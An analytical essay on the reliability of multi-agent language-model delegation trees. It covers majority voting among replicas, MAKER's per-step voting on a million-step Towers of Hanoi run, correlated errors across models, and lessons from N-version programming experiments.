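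The estimated loss of 46% is probably too high as well. The 57% comes from web searches that returned a single result, and measures how often the agent's next turn mentioned that result. Agents may have ignored some results because they were useless, and nothing is lost in those cases. The 94% comes mostly from one framework, and the calculation counts a misunderstood brief as a total loss, although a subagent that misunderstands its brief usually still returns something useful.

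Splitting a task among agents can also be worthwhile. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) had agents reconcile ledgers of different lengths. They measured how much a single agent's accuracy fell as its context filled and how much each handoff reduced accuracy, and predicted from these that splitting would become worthwhile at about 10 steps. Splitting was worthwhile in tests with 20, 50 and 100 steps. These are steps in the task, so the result supports splitting long jobs but not adding levels of managers. The finding may differ from He's because these agents handed over a running balance, which is short and exact, rather than a summary of web pages, which leaves out most of what the agent read.

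Adding levels without adding agents also means each manager directs fewer agents. If messages travel both ways, the spectral radius is about 3.5 when one manager directs 12 other agents, and about 2.4 in the bridge tree, which also has 13 agents. With the same β and δ, a false claim would therefore spread more slowly at first in the deeper tree. But the top agent's mistakes can still reach everyone, and an extra level gives agents another chance to lose part of the message.

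Some evidence comes from agents that choose how many levels deep to delegate. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, the trained model's successful runs on the DeepDive benchmark reached an average depth of 2.9 on tasks that a single agent could also solve, and 4 on tasks that only the delegating agent solved. On another benchmark, Oolong-Real, nearly all successful runs stopped at a depth of 1. The model therefore learned to go deeper on harder tasks, but this doesn't show that a shallower tree would have failed. The delegating agent was also 18 times slower than the single agent on the DeepDive tasks that both could solve. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a team of Anthropic's agents that had only messaging tools and organised itself. On a formal-proof task, a dozen helpers became sub-leads between the lead and the rest, but on a knowledge-base task the same model kept a flat team.

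Developers often cap depth in advance. The default limit in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* is 3, and according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), OpenAI's Codex CLI removes an agent's delegation tools once the agent reaches the limit. These caps stop trees from growing without end, and nobody seems to have derived them from measured error rates. Everyday use offers little data for setting them by error rate. Among 7,244 coding sessions with Claude Code and Codex that He examined, 7.8% used a subagent, and no subagent started another.

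## Running each subproblem several times and taking a majority vote

A manager that checks a report by reading it can miss an error that looks plausible, as the top agent did with the 60-tonne load. A majority vote among replicas doesn't depend on the manager noticing anything odd.

### Three replicas

Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as whether the main span can bear 150 tonnes. Each of three replicas is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if two replicas are wrong or if all three are. Any of the three replicas could be the one that is right while the other two are wrong, and each of these cases has probability e²(1 − e). All three are wrong with probability e³. The chance that the majority is wrong is therefore

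3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

| One replica wrong | Majority of three wrong | Majority of nine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.12% | less than 0.001% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.09% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 26.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 73.3% |

For small e the formula is about 3e², so voting reduces the error rate of good agents by a much larger factor than that of mediocre ones. Three replicas cut a 2% error rate by a factor of 17, but a 20% error rate only by about half.

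In the bridge tree, with an error rate of 2% and no checking, the chance of at least one mistake among the 13 agents was 23%. If three replicas did each agent's job and voted, the chance would be 1.5%. In the tree of 364 agents, three replicas would lower the chance from 99.9% to 35%, and five replicas would lower it to 2.8%.

The number of agents depends on whether a manager's replicas share subordinates. If each replica briefed its own subordinates, with three replicas of each, the bridge tree would grow from 13 agents to 3 + 27 + 243 = 273. To keep the total at 39, a manager's replicas must first agree on one set of briefs, send it out once, and then vote again on their conclusions from the reports.

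Engineers used majority voting long before anyone built language-model agents. In 1956 John von Neumann showed that a machine made of unreliable parts can compute reliably if the parts fail rarely enough and the machine carries each signal on several lines and repeatedly takes majorities. Triple modular redundancy runs three copies of a circuit and takes the majority of their outputs. The Czechoslovak computer SAPO used it in the 1950s, and satellites often use it today.

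The vote counter can fail too. Most hardware designs have only one, because a three-bit majority circuit is much simpler than the circuits whose outputs it compares. The Saturn rockets' computer had three vote counters at each stage, so that no single failure could make the result wrong. In a delegation tree, a program can count the votes almost without error if the answers are numbers or yes/no. If the answers are paragraphs and the language model that compares them picks the wrong one 2% of the time, three replicas with an error rate of 2% give a final error rate of 2.1%, slightly worse than a single replica.

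### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. It applies when voters choose between two answers, one of them right, and each voter has the same probability p of being right, independently of the others. The number of voters is odd, to avoid ties. If p is above one half, a larger group is more likely to reach the right majority, and the probability of a right majority approaches 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, that probability approaches 0.

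Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, give a limit on how often n voters can go wrong when p is above one half:

chance of a wrong majority ≤ exp(−2n(p − ½)²)

The chance of error therefore falls at least exponentially with the number of voters, but the bound is loose. For nine voters who are each wrong 20% of the time, the bound on the majority's error rate is 20%, while the true rate is 2.0%.

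Independence is the condition replicas are most likely to break. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) points out that Condorcet's voters form their judgments without talking to each other before the vote. A manager that shows one replica's answer to the next breaks this condition. Replicas that never communicate can still share a cause of error, such as the same misleading document, and *Odds Law* (2026) proves that some errors may then remain no matter how many voters the manager adds.

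### When voting makes the answer worse

The last row of the table shows that adding replicas can make the wrong answer more likely to win. If replicas are wrong 60% of the time on a question with only one possible wrong answer, a single replica is right 40% of the time, a majority of three 35%, and a majority of nine 27%.

A good average doesn't rule this out, because the condition applies to each question separately. Suppose replicas are right 95% of the time on eight questions in ten and 20% of the time on the other two. Their average is 80%, and applying the formula for three voters to that average gives a vote that is right 89.6% of the time. The vote is actually right 81.5% of the time, only 1.5 percentage points better than a single replica. With nine replicas the figure drops to 80.4%, and with unlimited replicas to 80%, because the vote then gets every easy question right and every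 hard one wrong.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a case in *DIANOIA* where voting seems to have lowered accuracy. They gave a small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the 30 problems of a 2025 American school mathematics competition. A single run solved 21 (70.0%), and a vote among five runs solved 17 (56.7%). They attribute the loss to problems that the model solves less than half the time. The confidence intervals, 53% to 87% and 40% to 73%, overlap widely, so the difference could easily be chance.

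A low success rate is also not enough for the explanation to hold, because the answers in this competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and wrong replicas could give many different ones. Suppose a replica is right 40% of the time. If every wrong replica gives the same wrong number, the right answer wins a vote of five only 32% of the time. If no two wrong replicas ever agree, the right answer is the most common whenever at least two replicas are right, which happens 66% of the time. So when there are many possible wrong answers, accepting the most common answer can help even if p is below one half, because the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. If voting really did harm in this test, the replicas were probably repeating the same wrong numbers.

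The same study describes the opposite difficulty, in which correct answers vary too much to form a majority. Two programs can do the same job correctly and have almost no code in common. Voting raised the model's score from 76.0% to 78.0% on 500 short programming tasks, and from 81.8% to 82.3% on 400 tasks that involve calling software functions. Yang and colleagues attribute these small gains to the variety of correct answers, but that is probably only part of the reason. When they picked the best of three programs by running them, which doesn't require matching text, the score on the programming tasks was 78.4%, barely higher than with voting. For many of the tasks, the model may not have produced a correct program in any of its attempts.

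Fortuna and Bertalanič tested voting on a much larger scale. They ran 13 open models with up to 30 replicas each on five sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and accepted the most common answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a single replica was right 34.3% of the time and a vote of five was right 34.1% of the time, although at least one of 30 replicas was right on 54.4% of the problems. Voting among five replicas raised accuracy from 18.0% to 18.7% on a harder version of these problems, and from 29.7% to 31.3% on competition mathematics.

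Their explanation is that a vote among many copies of one model settles on that model's most common answer, so accuracy can rise no higher than the share of questions on which that answer is right. A calculation on this basis matched the measured results to within half a percentage point on average. The researchers used small models and asked them to answer before explaining, which lowers accuracy on arithmetic. Letting replicas read other replies and revise their own helped far more than voting, raising accuracy on GSM8K by about 27 points. The rise was the same with one other replica as with 29.

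### Voting on each step or on the finished work

A manager can hold a vote at the end of a long job or along the way. Suppose a job has 100 steps and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. One agent completes the whole job correctly 37% of the time. If three replicas each do the whole job and the manager accepts the version that at least two of them agree on, the result is right only 30% of the time, because two of the three must get all 100 steps right. This is worse than using one agent. If the replicas instead vote after every step and all continue from the agreed result, the error rate per step falls to about 0.03% and the job succeeds 97% of the time. Both methods use 300 steps of work.

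Voting at each step works better than voting once at the end, because an error affects only one vote. With a single vote at the end, an error at step 60 makes a replica's final answer wrong even if its other 99 steps are right, and replicas that make errors at different steps end with different answers. Even two correct answers would almost never match if they were written as free text, so a manager should hold the vote on the figures for the loads report, such as the peak in tonnes, before anyone writes it.

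*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* takes this to the extreme with a system called MAKER, which splits the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into single moves. In the puzzle, the player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each agent makes one move. It receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk, and it returns its move and the new position. It doesn't see the rest of the history, so the text it must read doesn't get longer as the job goes on.

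MAKER keeps running new replicas of a step until one answer leads every other by a fixed margin of k votes, and then accepts that answer. It stops after k votes when the replicas all agree, and runs more only on steps where they differ.

The chance that the right answer wins is easiest to find when there is one wrong rival. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, and its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now reverse every vote. The wrong answer ends k ahead, and the probability is (1 − p)^(w+k) × p^w. The first probability is (p/(1 − p))^k times the second, whatever the value of w. Since this holds for every pair of sequences, it also holds for the totals, so the right answer wins with odds of (p/(1 − p))^k to 1. As a probability, that is

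1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Each additional vote in the lead multiplies the odds that the leading answer is right by p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a single replica is right. With p = 0.99, the odds are 99 to 1 for a lead of one vote, 9,801 to 1 for a lead of two, and 970,299 to 1 for a lead of three.

Towers of Hanoi with twenty disks takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and if one wrong move wins its vote, every later agent starts from a wrong position. If each replica is right with probability p = 0.99 and a move needs a lead of k = 3 votes to win, about one step in 970,300 goes wrong, and the chance of finishing without an error is 34%. With k = 4, about one step in 96 million goes wrong, and the chance is 99%. Raising k from 3 to 4 increases the average number of replicas per step from 3.1 to 4.1. A simple majority of three would leave about 312 wrong moves. Even a majority of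 five would make nearly ten times as many errors as a lead of three, while using more replicas.

Because the odds multiply, the lead that a job needs grows only with the logarithm of its length. With p = 0.99, a job 99 times as long needs just one more vote of lead for the same chance of success. The total amount of work for a job of s steps therefore grows in proportion to s × ln s. The lead and the work depend much more on p:

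| Chance that one replica gets a step right | Lead needed for a 95% chance of completing 1,048,575 steps | Average replicas per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

MAKER's formulas also show how much extra work it takes to vote less often. If a replica works through m steps before each vote, it gets them all right with probability p^m, so useful votes become rarer as m grows. The expected work grows by a factor of about 1/p^(m−1), which is exponential in m. With p = 0.99 and the same target of 95%, voting every 10 steps takes 1.1 times as much work as voting on every step, voting every 100 steps takes twice as much, and voting every 1,000 steps takes about 17,000 times as much. These figures assume that only one wrong version competes with the right one. There is thus little reason to vote on every small action of a reliable agent, but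 the work rises steeply once there are enough steps between votes that most replicas make a mistake.

### The million-step run

The researchers first measured several models' error rates on single moves, then used the formulas to estimate what the full puzzle would cost with each. The cheapest choice among the commercial models they compared was gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Its error rate was well below 1%, so a lead of three was enough. Reasoning models priced above any in the comparison would have cost more even without errors. In the full run, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Replicas settled most steps in the first three votes, and the number of undecided steps then fell exponentially, as the theory predicts. MAKER also discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, but one step still took 18 rounds because several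 replicas misread the position in the same way.

The run is strong evidence that voting on each step can make a very long job reliable, but the puzzle suited the method unusually well. The researchers wrote the strategy into every brief, so each step had exactly one right answer and no agent had to work out a plan. The position of 20 disks is a short list of numbers that contains everything the next agent needs. A program could check whether two replies were identical. And because the researchers knew the right move at every step, they could measure p before choosing k, which a town can't do when it doesn't know whether its bridge is safe. The researchers say their experiment tests how well agents carry out a plan, not whether they can find one.

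A version of the system that multiplies large numbers takes a small step toward planning. Some agents propose ways to split a problem in two, and others vote on which proposal to use. The voters choose from a list of candidates, so the proposals need not match word for word. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and 95% of the products of two six-digit numbers. Voting on how to split a problem comes closer to what a manager in a delegation tree does, although multiplication still has an exact answer and a standard way of dividing the work.

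The formulas also assume that every step is about equally hard. *LEAD* (2026) tested the same voting rule on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two groups of counters swap ends of a row by sliding and jumping. With 12 counters in each group, the puzzle takes only 168 moves, but error rates differ greatly between moves. Voting with a lead of three was not enough, and progress with o4-mini stalled at this size. LEAD got further by having agents look a few moves ahead and combining the predictions from neighbouring steps.

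By MAKER's formula, a million-step job with p = 0.99 and k = 4 succeeds 99% of the time. Suppose replicas get one of those steps right only 40% of the time, against a single wrong rival. The right answer then wins that step 16% of the time, so the whole job succeeds about 16% of the time. Raising the lead k to ten makes the other steps almost perfect but lowers the job's chance of success to below 2%. The MAKER paper also warns that a single step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long job. Steps in a delegation tree normally vary widely in difficulty.

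*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical study, describes another difference between votes and checks. It lists MAKER among the systems in which agents cross-check small claims, but says the resemblance is only structural. In the study's model, a check settles a claim for certain. MAKER instead draws repeated random samples, which make a wrong answer unlikely but don't test any answer against the rules of the puzzle.

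### Votes taken in layers

Voting in layers can be less accurate than a single vote of all the workers, though it fits the structure of a hierarchy. For example, the top agent could ask three managers the same question, and each manager could ask three workers and report their majority answer. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) compares the two methods using every possible combination of nine yes-or-no votes and no live agents. If each worker is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, a single vote of all nine is wrong 1.96% of the time, and a vote in three groups of three is wrong 3.02% of the time.

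If each replica is wrong with probability 0.2, the majority of a group of three is wrong with probability 3 × 0.2² − 2 × 0.2³ = 10.4%. Applying the same formula to 10.4% gives 3.02%, the probability that a majority vote among three such groups is wrong.

Suppose four of the nine workers wrongly think the span is strong enough, two under the first manager and two under the second. Both managers report that it is strong enough, and the top agent accepts this by two to one, although five of the nine workers disagreed. Each manager reports only a verdict, which is the same whether its workers voted 2 to 1 or 3 to 0, so the size of the majority is lost, just as the condition about pier 3 was. Of the 512 possible combinations of nine votes, 54 give a different result when they pass through managers than in a direct majority vote of all nine workers.

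The accuracy lost by voting in layers instead of all at once grows with depth. With 27 workers who are each wrong 20% of the time, a single vote of all 27 is wrong about 0.02% of the time, while three layers of votes in groups of three are wrong 0.27% of the time, about 12 times as often. In the worst arrangement, 4 wrong workers can outvote 5 right ones in two layers, 8 can outvote 19 in three, and 16 can outvote 65 in four.

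Managers can fix this by reporting how many of their workers answered yes. The top agent can then add the counts and get the same result as a single vote among all nine workers, with an error rate of 1.96%. It still receives three messages instead of nine, and each message grows only from one bit to two. When the answers are numbers instead of yes or no, each manager has to report each distinct answer and how many workers gave it, because an answer that came second in every group may still be the most common one overall.

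## When the repeated runs share the same mistake

The formulas for majority voting assume that replicas err independently of one another. Suppose instead that on 1% of questions something leads every replica to the same wrong answer, and that on the other 99% each replica errs independently 5% of the time. A vote among three replicas always fails on the misleading questions and fails 0.7% of the time on the others, so its error rate is

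0.01 + 0.99 × (3 × 0.05² − 2 × 0.05³) = 1.7%

| Replicas | Majority wrong, no shared errors | Majority wrong, 1% shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 1.0% |
| no limit | 0% | 1.0% |

Shared errors cause only about one in six of a single replica's mistakes, but more than half of those that survive a vote of three and nearly all of those that survive a vote of nine. With nine replicas, halving the shared error rate would nearly halve the error rate after voting, while halving the independent error rate would barely change it.

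This floor matters much more in a large tree. If every agent's job has a 1% chance of a shared error and managers check nothing, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the tree is at least 12% for the 13 agents of the bridge example and at least 97% for 364 agents, however many replicas are run. With a shared error rate of 0.1%, the minimum for the larger tree is still 31%.

A shared cause of error can do harm without misleading every run. Krishnamaneni and Kurni model nine workers that vote on an answer. Each worker errs 20% of the time in ordinary cases and 80% of the time in the one case in ten where the evidence is misleading. Overall, the majority is wrong 11.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% if no evidence were misleading. In the misleading cases, voting raises the error rate from 80% for a single worker to 98% for the majority. If each worker erred only 40% of the time in those cases,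 nine votes would reduce the error rate to 27%, and more votes would reduce it further.

Researchers often describe this dependence by the correlation between two replicas' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The appendix to *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) works out what it does to a vote. If each of N replicas is right with probability p and the correlation is ρ, the share of replicas that are right has a variance of

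p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The variance shrinks towards zero as N grows only if ρ is 0, in which case a large group reliably has a share close to p. Otherwise the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, so even a very large group sometimes goes wrong together. In the example with 1% shared errors, ρ is about 0.16, and by this measure any number of replicas gives no more information than about six independent ones.

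*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) contains a proof of the floor for a more gradual kind of sharing, in which each question is harder or easier for all the models at once. If models are right with probability α, the error rate of a very large group approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that decide whether each model errs (a different quantity from the 0.16 above). With ρ = 0.5, the floor is 1.0% for models that are right 95% of the time and 11.7% for models that are right 80% of the time. In this model, no other way of counting the same votes does better than a majority.

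### What the replicas have in common

Replicas can share a mistake for at least four reasons, and each has a different remedy.

| What the replicas share | Bridge example | Change that could expose the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Three copies of one model confuse a lorry's empty weight with its loaded weight | A different model |
| Training data | Models from three companies learned the same outdated safety rule from the web | A current document |
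| The input | The records give the span's strength as 510 tonnes instead of 150 | A second source, such as the original drawings |
| The brief | The manager asks all three workers for the average load | A second manager, who reads the request from above separately |

Changing the model doesn't help with the last two, because models from three different companies will all read 510 tonnes in the same records and report it accurately.

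### Where the replicas branch

Repeated runs can reveal only errors made below the last agent or text they all depend on. An error at or above that point, such as a faulty brief, reaches every run and appears in all their results.

In the bridge example, the top agent gets the load the town needs only if it asks for the right thing, the loads manager briefs its worker correctly, and the traffic worker does the sums correctly. Suppose each agent independently has a 2% chance of making a mistake, and that wrong branches give the same wrong figure. The table shows the effect of running three replicas at each point.

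| Part that runs three times | Agents in the tree | Mistakes that comparison can reveal | Load figure wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | none | 5.9% |
| The traffic worker | 15 | the worker's | 4.1% |
| The loads manager and its workers | 21 | the worker's and the loads manager's | 2.4% |
| The whole tree | 39 | all three agents' | 1.0% |

Running the traffic worker three times takes little extra compute, but it leaves two thirds of the risk. Even thirty runs would not bring the risk below 4.0%.

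The 2.4% figure is optimistic for this mistake, because three managers who read the top agent's vague phrase may well make the same guess. Even running three complete trees can't expose a mistake in how the town worded its question, because all three start from that question.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers tried this remedy long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a voter picks the majority output. Engineers already used spare copies of hardware, but the NASA study *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains why copying software doesn't protect against faults in the same way. Hardware parts wear out independently, while a fault in a design is there from the start, so every copy of the program contains it. Separate teams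 were supposed to avoid this by making different mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs.

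Two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. If each version had failed independently at its own measured rate, this would have happened about 127 times. Three or more failed together 704 times, compared with an expected count of less than one. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Some of the shared faults came from ordinary misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame for these faults. In a questionnaire, the programmers named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest. In a preliminary analysis, all the common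 faults involved versions from both universities, and even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest this may be because compilers and tests tend to catch faults that only one programmer makes and miss those that several make. Similarly, if managers in a delegation tree are good at catching mistakes that only one worker makes, a larger share of the errors they miss could be ones that every worker makes.

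Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the experiment. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked casually on a small problem, without the strict procedures the method requires and with too little testing. In a study of six versions by Avizienis's group, the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

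Knight and Leveson quote and answer their critics' objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). Programs can fail on the same input because of faults that look unrelated, so counting identical faults does not measure whether programs fail together. Knight and Leveson found no sign that the critics' group had tested for independence in its own experiment, and they noted that its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers little room to differ. Their best evidence was the NASA experiment, which used 20 programs and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. Its development method was close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics was on the team.

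The critics were right that voting helps. Among the 27 versions, a vote of three failed on about 4 inputs in 100,000 on average, compared with 70 for a single version. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 17, but at the measured failure rates, independent failures would have given a factor of more than 600. Knight and Leveson claimed only that predictions that assume independence can be far too optimistic, not that the method doesn't work. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independent failures at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need.

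Writing several versions of a program was expensive, so N-version programming was mostly limited to safety-critical systems. Language models have now made extra versions cheap, and according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with the method again.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both got it wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer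 on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

Models from the same developer agreed on their joint mistakes only 2 to 7 percentage points more often. Agreement was also higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, by 13.5 points on the first leaderboard and 5 points on the second.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found, with a different measure, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if they err independently. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

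A stronger model may still be a better replica. The floor depends on how many questions most replicas get wrong together, and stronger models get fewer questions wrong. Two models that each get 5% of questions wrong, always the same ones, share fewer mistakes than two that each get 30% wrong and overlap on a third of those. Flawed questions could also exaggerate the trend. If a question's official answer is wrong, good models will agree on the right one, which will count as a shared error.

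Newer studies compared a vote among models with the best single model. *SLMJury* (2026) used panels of three small models that gave yes-or-no verdicts. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models on questions about images, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 on legal questions.

| Study | Best single model | Vote | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SLMJury* (best of ten panels) | 89.55% | 89.61% | not given |
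| *Hidden Clones* | 86.3% | 86.7% | 95.1% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 90.5% | 84.3% | 98.4% |

In the legal test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In the image test, five of the 17 models came from one family, and on 2.5% of the questions the majority outvoted a right answer from the best model. The last column overstates what a better method of combining answers could achieve, because some of the right answers in a large group are lucky guesses. Voting also avoids having to choose one model, which is useful because a designer may not know in advance which will be best. Even so, if 15 reasonably good models erred independently, their majority would almost always be right, but the actual majority failed on about one question in six.

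*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports some evidence to the contrary. Its committees of different models had error correlations low enough for voting to work in practice, mainly on tasks with a short list of possible answers. The two findings are compatible, because voting can clearly outperform the average model without outperforming the best one.

Shared errors also affect how many votes a manager should require. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses the votes of 28 models on four tasks to show that the best threshold depends on how errors coincide and on the relative harm of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting. For the bridge, where a wrong yes is much worse than a wrong no, the manager should probably require more than a simple majority to say yes.

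Similar models are also poor checkers of each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers, and every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). A manager that runs on the same model as its workers may therefore accept their mistakes too easily.

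### Discarding suspicious replies

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, the paper on MAKER, the system that voted on each move of the Towers of Hanoi, checked for shared errors before the million-step run. It ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 random steps, and no step went wrong in both runs. But a sample of that size can easily miss rare shared errors. If one step in 10,000 misled every replica, the test would still find none 37% of the time, and the full puzzle would contain about 105 of these steps.

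If errors were independent, the first two replies should both have been wrong on no more than one or two steps in the full run reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Both were wrong on many more steps when the researchers allowed long replies and used a program to repair badly formatted ones. The number fell when they discarded badly formatted replies instead.

They also discarded replies longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model treated a disk that lay under another as movable, so it found three legal moves instead of the one the rules guaranteed, and it repeated the same reasoning until it reached the limit. Long replies were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate.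 The main benefit was that fewer steps had two wrong replies.

Discarding replies did not help with the step that needed 18 votes, because the wrong replies were short and tidy. They read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was disk 2, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. The two wrong replies printed in the paper made the same move but wrote the resulting position differently, so the program counted them as separate answers. This split the wrong votes, which a vote on the move alone would have combined, and helped the right answer win.

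The method works only when an agent's confusion shows in its output. A worker agent whose brief tells it to calculate the average traffic load sends back a short, well-formatted report, even if the brief asked for the wrong figure.

### A system that assumes independence

In *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Patel, Surendira and colleagues at Lyzr, a company that sells agent software, make a much stronger claim for voting. Their system splits a job into small actions, gives each action to five replicas, groups similar answers and accepts the largest group's answer. If no group is large enough, it adds replicas, up to 13. Using models that err 5% of the time, they report 3.4 errors per million actions, the "Six Sigma" standard from manufacturing.

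The proof assumes that replicas err independently. Patel and colleagues also report error correlations of 0.42 for replicas of one model, 0.18 when they vary the temperature, and 0.08 for models from different families. In their formula for correlated errors, replicas share a single outcome with probability ρ and err independently otherwise, so the error rate can't fall below ρ times the error rate of one replica. With a correlation of 0.08 and a replica error rate of 5%, the minimum is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, more than 1,000 times the number they report.

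They nevertheless conclude that the system can tolerate a correlation of up to about 0.99. This seems to be an algebra mistake, because their expression for the highest tolerable correlation gives 1 minus that correlation. With 13 replicas, the correct value is about 0.00005. The measured error rate is also hard to reconcile with the measured correlation. They report an error of 0.11% for five replicas, which is almost exactly what we would expect if the replicas made errors independently, but their formula gives 0.5% with a correlation of 0.08.

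Adding replicas wouldn't remove these errors, because the system adds more only when the first five disagree, and replicas that make the same mistake agree. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct a bias that all the agents share.

### Making the replicas differ

Using different models is the easiest way to make replicas differ, but the measured gains are small. By the formula that Patel and colleagues use, replacing one model with models from several families would lower the floor from 2.1% to 0.4%. In the three comparisons with the best single model, however, the vote was better by 0.06 and 0.4 percentage points in two and worse by 6.2 points in the third.

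The mix of models matters as well as the number of runs. In the example with 1% shared errors, three copies of one model give a wrong majority 1.7% of the time. If a manager replaces two of the copies with two different models that are each wrong 8% of the time but share no errors with any other model, the rate falls slightly to 1.5%, even though the new models are weaker. If the manager replaces only one copy, the rate rises to 2.0%, because the two remaining copies still outvote the new model whenever they share an error.

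A different method can help more, particularly if it uses different evidence. In the financial chain that Singh and Pawar tested, GPT-4o and the program with reference values together found 97.7% of the false figures in the researcher's text, exactly the share expected if their misses were independent. In the final text they found 76.3%, compared with the 84% expected under independence, though some of the figures had dropped out by then. For the bridge, one worker could estimate the load from traffic counts and another from weighbridge records.

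Using different methods is not enough to prevent shared mistakes when parts of the problem itself are hard. The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment chose their own algorithms and wrote programs that differed widely in structure, length and data, but the programs still failed on the same inputs.

Rewording the brief might help when a particular wording confuses a model. The MAKER researchers suggest this for steps with unusually high error rates but did not test it. An older experiment by John Kelly and Avizienis produced 18 programs from three specifications, each in a different language. A vote among three programs failed 20% of the time, compared with 27% for a single program, though the figures don't show how much the different specifications contributed. One person had written all three specifications, so Knight and Leveson considered the specifications' independence "syntactic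 only". Similarly, a manager that wrongly believes the town wants the average load will ask for the average however it words the brief.

Two managers who write their briefs separately could expose that mistake. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which engineers wrote two independent specifications in a formal language and checked mathematically whether they were consistent before anyone wrote a program. The engineers found faults and repaired them early. In a delegation tree, an agent could compare two briefs before any worker starts. This would take much less compute than running two complete branches, though free text is harder to compare than a formal language.

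Splitting the problem differently in each replica makes the replicas more independent, because each then has its own briefs and subproblems. One tree might divide the bridge question into loads, records and ground. Another might divide it by the ways the bridge could fail, such as collapse in a traffic jam, wear over the years or movement of the foundations. Agents in the second tree would have to consider the worst jam, so they would probably find the peak load. None of the experiments above varied how agents split the problem, so the size of the gain is unknown.

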